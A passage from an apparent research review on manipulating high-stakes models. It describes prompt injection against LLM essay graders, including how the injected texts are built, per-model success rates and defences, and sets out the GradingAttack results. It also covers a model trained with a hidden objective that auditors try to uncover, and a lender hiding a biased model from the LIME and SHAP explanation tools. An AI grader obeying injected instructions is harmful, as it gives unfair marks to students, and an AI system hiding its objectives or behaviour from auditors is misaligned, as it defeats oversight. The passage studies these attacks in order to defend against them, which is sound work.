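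Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer. Their three experiments covered padding, writing style and off-topic answers, but not answers containing instructions to the scorer.

### One text for every question

A language model receives the teacher's rubric and the student's answer in the same input, so it may follow an instruction in the answer as if the teacher had written it. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. Li, Filippov and colleagues tested it on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five language models graded the answers with and without the injected text, and the researchers averaged five gradings of each version.

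They used two measures. If $m_i$ is the original mark for answer $i$, $m'_i$ the mark with the added text, and $R_i$ the range of the marking scale, the *average score gain* over $N$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m'_i-m_i}{R_i}.$$

The *success rate* is the share of answers with $m'_i>m_i$. Suppose ten answers have marks from 0 to 4. If one rises from 0 to 4 and the rest stay the same, the average gain is 10% and the success rate is 10%. If four answers rise by one mark each, the average gain is still 10% but the success rate is 40%.

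The researchers tried three kinds of text:

- *Handwritten.* Five short texts that, for example, claim the rubric has changed or cast the grader as a lenient teacher.
- *Machine-refined.* A language model wrote a text, saw how it changed the marks on 20 practice answers, and revised it repeatedly.
- *Fabricated examples.* The student's answer came after 32 invented grading examples in which answers got full marks regardless of quality.

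The success rate averaged 56.9% overall. The table shows success rates as percentages for two of the three kinds of text. The warning is an instruction to the grader to ignore any attempt at manipulation. The filter, PIGuard, is a separate model that screens answers for injected instructions. The first column of results weights the four subjects equally.

| Grader | Handwritten: no defence | Handwritten: warning | Handwritten: filter | Fabricated examples: warning | Fabricated examples: filter |
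|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77 | 54 | 6 | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 56 | 22 | 56 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 95 | 7 | 73 | 18 |

The handwritten texts raised Llama's marks by an average of 61% of the scale, or about 2.4 marks on a four-mark question. A warning reduced the gain only to 55%, while the filter reduced it to 2%. With Claude, the same texts slightly lowered marks on the chemistry and earth science questions. Claude was still vulnerable to fabricated examples, which succeeded 20% to 72% of the time without a defence, depending on the subject.

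Machine-refined texts generally did worse than handwritten ones. Li, Filippov and colleagues suggest this is because the attacking model receives only a score, which doesn't show why an attempt failed. A student with no technical skill therefore loses little by writing the text by hand. The fabricated examples would be harder to use in an exam because the student would have to enter all 32, which a limit on answer length would prevent.

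The success rate also needs a control, because language models can give the same answer different marks each time, and averaging five gradings only reduces this variation. With Gemini and a warning, for instance, machine-refined texts had a success rate of 18% but an average gain of only 1.6% of the scale. Grading the unaltered answers a second time would show how many marks rise by chance.

The filter's results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers gave every flagged answer its original mark. A school wouldn't know that mark, so someone would have to remove the added text or grade the answer by hand. The filter caught all the handwritten texts in the shorter answers but only about three quarters of those in essays. It also wrongly flagged roughly four honest answers in 1,000. If one student in 1,000 cheats, most flags will be false alarms, as with altered medical images, so a flag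 alone would be poor grounds for a penalty.

### A grader that rejected most manipulation

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, January 2026) reports more reassuring results. Their grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, marked answers to school science questions from SciEntsBank, a public dataset. They replaced the answers with fixed texts, some with no content, some telling the grader to mark the answer correct, and some imitating the format of a grading result. The grader rejected over 90% of them.

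These texts replaced the students' answers, while those in the June study accompanied them. An input with no science in it is easy to reject as irrelevant. Most students who want a higher mark have something to submit, such as a half-right answer worth two marks out of four, and the grader then has to credit the science while ignoring the instruction. The January result is evidence that a student can't easily pass without an answer, but it doesn't measure how much a student with a partial answer could gain.

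The model was also much larger than the two open models in the June study. Size may help, but Li, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. When they attacked Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same family, on SciEntsBank questions, a simple role-play text succeeded 99.9% of the time. The two studies used different prompts and put the text in different places, so the best test would be to add the January texts to real answers and have the 72B model grade them.

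Tuning doesn't explain the difference. Deng, Farber and colleagues didn't tune their texts to the grader, but the handwritten texts in the June study weren't tuned either, and those usually worked better than the tuned ones.

### GradingAttack and how to measure success

*GradingAttack*, from February, tests two attacks on seven open models and five datasets. Only SciEntsBank contains real students' answers. The other four datasets consist of mathematics problems, with student answers simulated by 42 language models. One attack used gradients, which require full access to the model, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) that pushed the model towards the desired grade. The other added the role-play text. The gradient attack's average success rate ranged from 15% to 28% across datasets, and the role-play text's from 38% to 49%.

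Some of these rates overstate what a student could do, because a student can write only in the answer. On problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the role-play text succeeded 49% of the time when it came after the entire grading prompt, 30% when it came directly after the student's answer, and 19% or less when it came directly before the answer. The main results for Llama 3.1 8B match the 49% figure.

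Li, Filippov and colleagues rightly argue that a fall in grading accuracy is the wrong measure of an attack's success, because a student wants a higher mark. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct, and a strict grader passes 50 of those and none of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 70%. If an added text makes it pass everyone, 50 more students pass, yet accuracy rises to 80%. Their criticism that *GradingAttack* uses only this measure isn't quite accurate, because its success rate counts how often the grader gives the grade the attacker wanted.

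Accuracy does enter *GradingAttack*'s other measure, a "camouflage" score meant to reward attacks that leave overall accuracy unchanged and so attract less attention. With the paper's settings, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{\pi\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $s$ is the success rate and $q$ is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, capped at 0.99. At a given success rate, the score is lowest when accuracy halves and rises in both directions from there. An attack that left the grader with 1% of its accuracy would score as well as one that left it with 99%, although anyone checking the marks would notice the first immediately.

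The paper also reports that attacks are better camouflaged when they turn some correct answers into incorrect ones as well as the reverse. No student wants their correct answer marked wrong, so this result has little bearing on cheating in exams.

### Exams and courses

Estonia is considering using language models to grade its national school-leaving essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added one fixed instruction to 100 randomly chosen essays from a national trial exam. The marks GPT-4.1 gave rose by an average of 6.43 out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. The average gain was 24% of the scale, close to the 23% that handwritten texts gained from GPT-5 mini in the June study. Karjus and colleagues don't consider this a systematic test, and their grading prompt contained no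 warning about such instructions.

They propose that people keep the final say, for example by having a person and a model each mark every essay. The person would probably notice if an essay contained an instruction to the grader. A rule that only compares the two marks would be a weaker safeguard. In Estonia's current final-year exam, a third person marks an essay if the first two marks differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of a 27-mark scale, the two would have to differ by more than eight marks, and the average gain from the added text would usually be smaller than that.

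*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a university course with 1,028 students in which GPT-4 graded assignments, and 47% of the students said they had tried to manipulate it. The grader was very vulnerable to manipulation, even though the prompt for at least one assignment told it to ignore changes to the grading criteria. However, the teachers found the attempts easy to detect.

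These students had many more opportunities than the attacker in the June study. They could read the grading prompt, run each assignment through the grader about 80 times, and submit the result they liked best. The course was about generative AI, so its students probably knew and cared more about such tricks than most students do. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, suggests that students may be more tempted to try them when no person grades their work.

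Automated graders of programming assignments can also be manipulated. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 kinds of manipulation on six language models that graded code. They counted a manipulation as successful only if it raised the score by more than 15%, and the most effective combination of model and manipulation succeeded 97% of the time.

### Dropout and admissions models

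There is little evidence on whether models that predict student dropout or help decide admissions are robust to manipulation. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used adversarial training on models that predict how students will do in online courses, aiming to make explanations of the predictions more consistent. The models kept their ordinary accuracy, but neither that nor more consistent explanations would show whether a student could fool them. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) compared a dropout model's performance with and without protected attributes, which tests fairness and accuracy, not resistance to manipulation.

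Students' incentives are also less clear in student prediction than in grading. Some students may want to look worse than they are if a high risk score brings tutoring or money, but they will want to look better if it could make them lose a place or a scholarship. A model that counts how often students open course pages would be easy to influence in either direction, since a student can click on pages without reading them.

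Colleges and schools may have a motive to manipulate predictions, and better means than students. They enter the grades, attendance and enrolment status that a student can't change, and they can alter many records at once. A college would gain by recording every absence if funding followed the number of students at risk, or by recording fewer if a regulator penalised high predicted dropout. It could also influence predictions without false entries, such as by moving struggling students to part-time study, much as doctors choose among true billing codes. In admissions, a school could inflate the grades of all its applicants.

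A test that holds fixed every field the student can't control would miss manipulation by the institution. The tester needs one set of permitted changes for the student and another for the institution, and should check for errors in both directions.

Manipulation can also hurt students whose records nobody has touched. The dropout model in the 2021 study flags a fixed share of students, based on the dropout rate in earlier years. About 41% of the online students dropped out, so at that rate the model would flag 410 students in a group of 1,000. If a student near the cutoff fakes a higher risk to get tutoring, another student loses a place on the list. Robust accuracy doesn't count the other student's loss as an error, because it covers only changes to a student's own record.

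## Whether interpretability explains or prevents the failures

Most of the attacks on loan, medical and grading models show that an altered input changes the output, but not why. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs. People who expect it to help with robustness make three claims: that it explains why attacks work, that it finds weaknesses that testing misses, and that models people can read are harder to fool. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others, since a bank could, for example, know why its model fails and still have no way to fix it.

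### Patterns that predict well and change easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples result from ordinary learning. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, even one that people can't see and that a small change to the input can reverse.

In their terms, a feature is any number $f(x)$ calculated from the input. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

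$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,$$

and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z\in U(x)}y\,f(z)\Big]>0.$$

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 on average in photographs of cats and −0.1 in photographs of dogs. The texture helps to tell cats from dogs, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.3 in any photograph can change the averages to −0.2 for cats and +0.2 for dogs, so that it indicates the wrong animal.

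To show that models use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and made a small change that led the network to output that class.
3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "ship".
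4. They trained a new network on these photographs and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Almost every label in its training data looked wrong to a person. Only the small changes connected the photographs to their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs.

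In a harder version, every photograph of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people could see in the training data would answer wrongly. The new network still got 43.7% right.

This explanation fits lending well, where the fragile features are easy to see. Stated income, for example, predicts repayment, but an applicant can change the stated figure by typing a different number. When Kireev and colleagues removed the fields that applicants could manipulate, their home-loan model did little better than guessing.

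### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They first repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4% for the two versions. They then used a method by Nakkiran to change photographs in ways that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. Networks trained on these photographs, relabelled as before, scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

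Crawford and colleagues call such attacks "adversarial bugs" because they seem to exploit weaknesses specific to one network. They are also easier to disrupt than ordinary PGD attacks. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts restored the original label in about 86% of cases, compared with 4.5% for PGD.

Bugs matter most when the attacker can make only tiny changes. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack on an ordinary network shifted the outputs of the other networks. About 40% of attacks limited to 3/255 shifted those outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with only 0.2% of attacks limited to 8/255.

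A defence can reduce the bugs without making the fragile features harder to manipulate. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. But manipulating the features that the networks shared still took an average change of only about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13/255.

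### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A layer with 100 values has room for only 100 directions at right angles, but it can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. This works because few features are active at once.

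The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Suppose 50 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1. An ordinary input that activates two of them at strength 1 adds 0.2 to the reading for feature $j$. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as feature $j$ would add if it were fully present.

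*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. The paper is tentative about how much this explains about real networks.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features to predict attacks. In small networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes, the best attack they calculated from the weights closely matched the one PGD found, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). When they gave the network one dimension per class, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the output also altered the correct answer.

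They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten.

But that 0.16 comes from attacks that succeeded, so giving every class its own dimension did not remove the adversarial examples. Superposition in earlier layers might explain the ones that remained. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the image experiments measured interference at the output, not among features recovered from inside the network.

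*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the paper's toy networks, vulnerability increased with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both.

Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly in a full-sized image network, using sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into many features that are each rarely active. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

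The fragile-feature explanation could also account for the autoencoder result. If adversarial training makes a network discard fragile features, the network has fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall as a side effect, and the robustness would come from discarding the features.

### What would separate the two explanations

Both explanations could be partly right, and much of the evidence fits either. For example, attacks often transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues say this happens because different models learn the same fragile patterns, while Stevinson and colleagues say it happens because similar data leads models to arrange their features in similar ways. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks transferred 98% of the time when the data forced every network into the same arrangement, and 5% when the arrangement was free to vary. Crawford and colleagues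 treat transfer as a sign that an attack uses features of the data, so their measure can't show which explanation is right.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled photographs because the small changes contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, the new network should do well only when its features overlap in a similar way. Researchers could test this by using the relabelled photographs to train a network that has ample room for every feature. Good results on ordinary photographs would favour the fragile-features explanation, and poor results would favour superposition.

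A more direct test would change the amount of superposition throughout a full-sized network, keep its data and accuracy the same, and measure robust accuracy with strong attacks. Gorton and Lewis say they have no method for doing this.

Superposition is not the only cause of adversarial examples. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on handwritten 3s and 7s had no hidden layer in which to pack features. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

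If superposition causes the failures, a network with more dimensions for representing features might be more robust without losing accuracy, but if fragile features cause them, making the network robust means giving up information that predicts the label. Fragile features seem the bigger problem for a loan form with a few dozen fields, because an applicant can lie about income regardless of how the network represents it. A bank can't use either explanation to determine how robust its own model is.

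### Finding weaknesses from the inside

Some researchers use a model's internal features to look for failures. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues searched for image patches that made a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They created the patches by altering the internal values of an image generator rather than pixels. The patches often contained something a person could recognise, which suggested what the classifier wrongly associated with that answer. The researchers then tested that association by pasting an ordinary photograph of the same thing into another image.

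An attack limited to invisible changes, such as AutoAttack at 8/255, would never find this kind of failure. Someone who knows the association can exploit it by pasting in a photograph, without using gradients.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors also attack a model's internal values directly. These *latent attacks* need less computation because the gradient passes through fewer layers. Casper and colleagues cite studies of image models in which robustness to latent attacks was a good indicator of robustness to input attacks. But a successful latent attack proves less than a successful input attack, since there may be no real input that produces those internal values.

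Casper and colleagues also hope that interpretability can provide evidence that a failure won't happen. Their example is a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from the model's internal values, that would be better evidence against tailoring than a set of sample conversations. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple to find the information. For one field on a loan form, trying every value is easier and gives a definite answer.

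There is little evidence that these methods beat ordinary testing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the parameters and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Interpretability tools helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result mainly supports giving auditors more access.

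An earlier benchmark, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), had less encouraging results. It planted 12 triggers in an image classifier and tested 16 tools that highlight which parts of an image influence the output. The tools often failed to reveal a trigger even in images that contained it.

### Explanations that someone can manipulate

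Banks are more likely to use tools that explain one decision at a time by giving each field a score. LIME creates many variants of a record, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP takes the difference between the record's output and the average output and divides it among the fields.

The explanation of a model's decision can change when the decision doesn't. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows that barely visible changes to a photograph can move the area the explanation highlights while the classifier's label stays the same. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that attackers can make images that get the wrong label and still produce a normal-looking explanation. A reviewer who relied on strange explanations to spot an attack would miss these images.

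The owner of a model can also deceive the person who audits it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how, using German Credit and two criminal justice datasets. For a lender, it works like this:

1. The lender builds the model it wants to hide, such as one that decides by gender alone.
2. It builds a harmless model that uses some unrelated field.
3. It generates variants of real records, as LIME and SHAP do, and trains a classifier to tell them from real records. This is possible because the variants combine values that seldom occur together.
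4. It deploys all three as one system. Records that look real go to the hidden model, and everything else goes to the harmless one.

Applicants then get decisions based on gender, while the explanation tool mostly queries the harmless model and identifies the unrelated field as important. The method fooled LIME more thoroughly than SHAP. An auditor who can only query the system and run an explanation tool could easily miss the switch, though one with access to the code might notice it. A vendor could presumably hide other unwanted behaviour in the same way.

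Even honest explanations have mathematical limits. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, such as SHAP, that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the record's output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each. The paper proves that when the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than guessing at predicting how a small change to a field will affect the output.

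Suppose a model uses only one field, income, and its average score is 0.5. If an applicant scores 0.3, completeness requires the explanation to assign income −0.2. That value is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score to 0.6 or lower it to 0.1. A tester can find out which by submitting the higher income.

### Explanations as an early warning

The preprint *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) suggests that lenders could use changes in a model's explanations as an early warning of attacks. Baviskar attacked a small neural network that predicts credit default. PGD lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. Baviskar reports that the SHAP explanations often became unstable before the headline measures got worse.

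The paper gives no figures for the stability of the explanations, so readers can't check this claim. The explanations could provide little early warning, because the smallest attack tested had already lowered the model's area under the curve to about 0.712. One entry in the reference list also has a placeholder instead of an identifier, which suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully.

An alarm based on SHAP scores also has a problem in principle, because the scores should change when an applicant's details change, even if the model is perfectly robust. In a linear model with independent fields, the score for income is its weight times the difference between the applicant's income and the average, so any false income changes it. The alarm would need to distinguish this normal change from a sign of trouble.

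Baviskar's measure also compares the explanation of an altered record with that of the original. A developer running tests has both records, but a lender with a new application has only the version the applicant submitted. The lender could look for unusual explanations across many applications, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If explanations are wrong in one case in ten, nobody knows which ones to trust.

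She also argues that, contrary to common belief, simple, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful fields. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She adds that many models usually fit a dataset almost equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one. She concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists.

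Ilyas and colleagues also provide some support, for a different reason. They argue that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on fragile patterns that people can't see. To get such an explanation, developers would have to change the training, not just add an explanation afterwards.

Other researchers doubt that readability is so valuable, or so easy to achieve:

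- Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), points out that a linear model with a huge number of processed inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network.
- London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors use many treatments without knowing how they work, and argues that careful proof of accuracy matters more than an explanation.
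- In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

London's argument is weaker when someone is trying to fool the model. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without explaining why, because no adversary is looking for cases where the drug fails.

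Rudin is mainly concerned with hidden mistakes and accountability, not attacks. The best robustness argument for her approach is that small readable models, such as linear scorecards and single decision trees, are easy to verify. If verification shows that the model is fragile, the bank will at least know before deploying it.

### A comparison on film music

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested directly whether a more readable model is harder to fool. They trained networks to predict eight ratings, such as sadness and tension, for short pieces of film music:

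- Two were opaque, and differed slightly in design.
- Two were adversarially trained versions of the opaque ones.
- One was a *concept bottleneck model*. It first scored the music on seven qualities that musicians recognise, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then calculated the ratings from those scores with a linear formula.

The researchers attacked all five models with small gradient-based changes to the audio data. The attack increased the opaque networks' errors the most. The concept bottleneck model was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks, although it had never been trained on attacks. Before the attack, the correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the opaque networks and 0.67 and 0.66 for the adversarially trained ones. Its robustness therefore seems to have come with a loss of accuracy similar to that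 of the adversarially trained networks.

Extra training data, rather than readability, may have made the difference. The opaque networks learned from 360 clips, while the concept bottleneck model also learned from musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips. One of the opaque networks had the same design as the concept bottleneck model, so the design alone doesn't explain the result. A fairer comparison would train another network on the same 5,000 clips to predict something unrelated to musical qualities.

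The attack was also crude, because its step size was twice the limit on changes, so every value that moved jumped straight to the top or bottom of its permitted range. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD also starts with steps that large, but then makes them smaller. Hoedt and colleagues used only this attack, so they can't rule out that the concept bottleneck model was merely harder to attack with gradients. The adversarial training was light too, with attacked examples only in every fifth pass through the data.

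The test set probably contained only 36 clips. The significance test seems to count each clip ten times, once per training run, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Hoedt and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task and one interpretable model, and call for broader tests.

People can read only the last step of this model. An opaque network still calculates the seven qualities, and an attacker can raise or lower them. But a listener could notice that the model had scored a harsh, clashing piece as melodious, and a doctor could check whether a model had correctly identified the signs of disease before accepting its diagnosis. Such checks could catch some attacks even if the model were no more robust, provided someone has time to do them.

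### Readable models and gaming

A readable model may also be easier to game. If a lender approves anyone who earns over 40,000 and has no missed payments, an applicant who learns this rule knows what to claim. A lender can keep a readable model secret, but the rule will probably leak if officials, auditors or rejected applicants have a right to see it.

Rudin argues that if people can game a model, its designers probably chose the wrong measures. Raising a credit score, for example, should require becoming a better borrower. But applicants can still report a false income, whatever formula the model uses.

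Opacity doesn't give much protection either, as Hashemi and Fathi's query-only search showed. The fields the model uses, and whether anyone checks them, matter more. The rearrest rules are easy to read, but a defendant can't easily change their age or record of previous offences.

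## What laws, regulators and standards ask for

Banks, hospitals and schools answer to different authorities, and few of those authorities have rules about deliberate manipulation. The European Union's AI Act includes a binding rule but doesn't specify how much manipulation a model must withstand. The new guidance on models that American bank regulators issued in April 2026 doesn't mention manipulation.

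### Article 15 of the AI Act

Most requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from most researchers in this field. It uses the word for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

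This description sets no limit on the size of the change, so it covers a loan applicant who forges payslips showing an extra 20,000 of income as well as someone who adds invisible noise to an image. Who counts as an unauthorised third party is less clear, because a loan applicant is allowed to fill in the form and a student is allowed to submit an essay. The more sensible reading is that the Act covers both when they cheat, since it lists adversarial examples without saying who must have made them. The phrase is harder to apply to a hospital or college that manipulates a system it operates itself, or to a vendor that plants a trigger in its own model.

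Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which attacks to test, what changes an attacker may make, or a minimum accuracy under attack. Developers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested for. Neither article prescribes the test, so a developer could report the result of a weak attack. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph on benchmarks doesn't mention cybersecurity, so it may not cover attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) analysed these provisions against the machine learning literature and found shortcomings that they hope standards and benchmarks will address.

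The *provider* must meet Article 15. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that trains a credit model for its own use is a provider, while a school that rents an automated grading system is only a user. The Act also binds providers outside the EU if they sell there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

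### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among its examples of high-risk uses. The Act covers these systems by two routes, which have different dates.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including creditworthiness assessment, education, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The rules for AI systems with these uses apply from 2 December 2027. Annex I lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and the rules for AI in products covered by those laws apply from 2 August 2028. Both dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers delayed the rules because standards and national authorities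 weren't ready, but chose dates that don't depend on when the standards appear.

The later date applies to medical devices that need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may escape the high-risk rules. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) had asked for device makers to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone, and objected when they were given duties under both device law and the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Omnibus lifts certain AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details, so device makers can't yet be sure how much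 of Article 15 will still apply to them.

Annex III doesn't clearly cover some of the models that people have most reason to manipulate. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the card fraud models in FraudBench would not be high-risk on that ground. Its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't obviously include software that checks doctors' claims, although Finlayson and colleagues found providers already adjusting their inputs in billing. A model that predicts which students will drop out could qualify, depending on how the college intends to use the predictions.

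According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. On that reading, a system that grades national exams would remain high-risk even if a teacher also marked every essay, as Karjus and colleagues propose for Estonia.

A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards, though systems for public authorities get stricter treatment. A bank could therefore put a credit model into service in November 2027 and use it for years without having to meet Article 15, even as attacks kept improving.

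### The European standards

Developers will mostly rely on *harmonised standards* to find out what "appropriate" means. These are technical documents that the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows one, authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which it asked for standards, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

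CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the standards, missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had reached the Official Journal by then. That standard covers the developer's quality management procedures, not how well a model resists attack.

The most relevant standard is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity. The version in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates from May 2026, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 7 May as the start of the enquiry, when national standards bodies and others can comment. The draft has a section on adversarial testing, with clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover red-team testing, in which people try to break the system by any means they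 can think of, and the events in a system's life that should trigger new tests. The draft goes well beyond Article 15 because a developer would have to write down part of a threat model.

The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, but it takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for credit, medical and grading models. CEN-CENELEC state that the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a developer can use another measure and justify the choice in its documentation. This is reasonable for a large image model, for which proofs are often infeasible. But a developer could use this option to avoid a test that its model would fail, unless someone competent reads the justification.

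The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation", which is narrower than Article 15. Kireev and colleagues showed that a size limit is unsuitable for loan and fraud records, because a large change can cost an attacker less than a small one. The draft's definition of model evasion has no size limit, and prompt injection is defined separately. Developers should therefore test large changes too, but a developer who read only the definition of adversarial examples could conclude that testing with invisible noise was enough.

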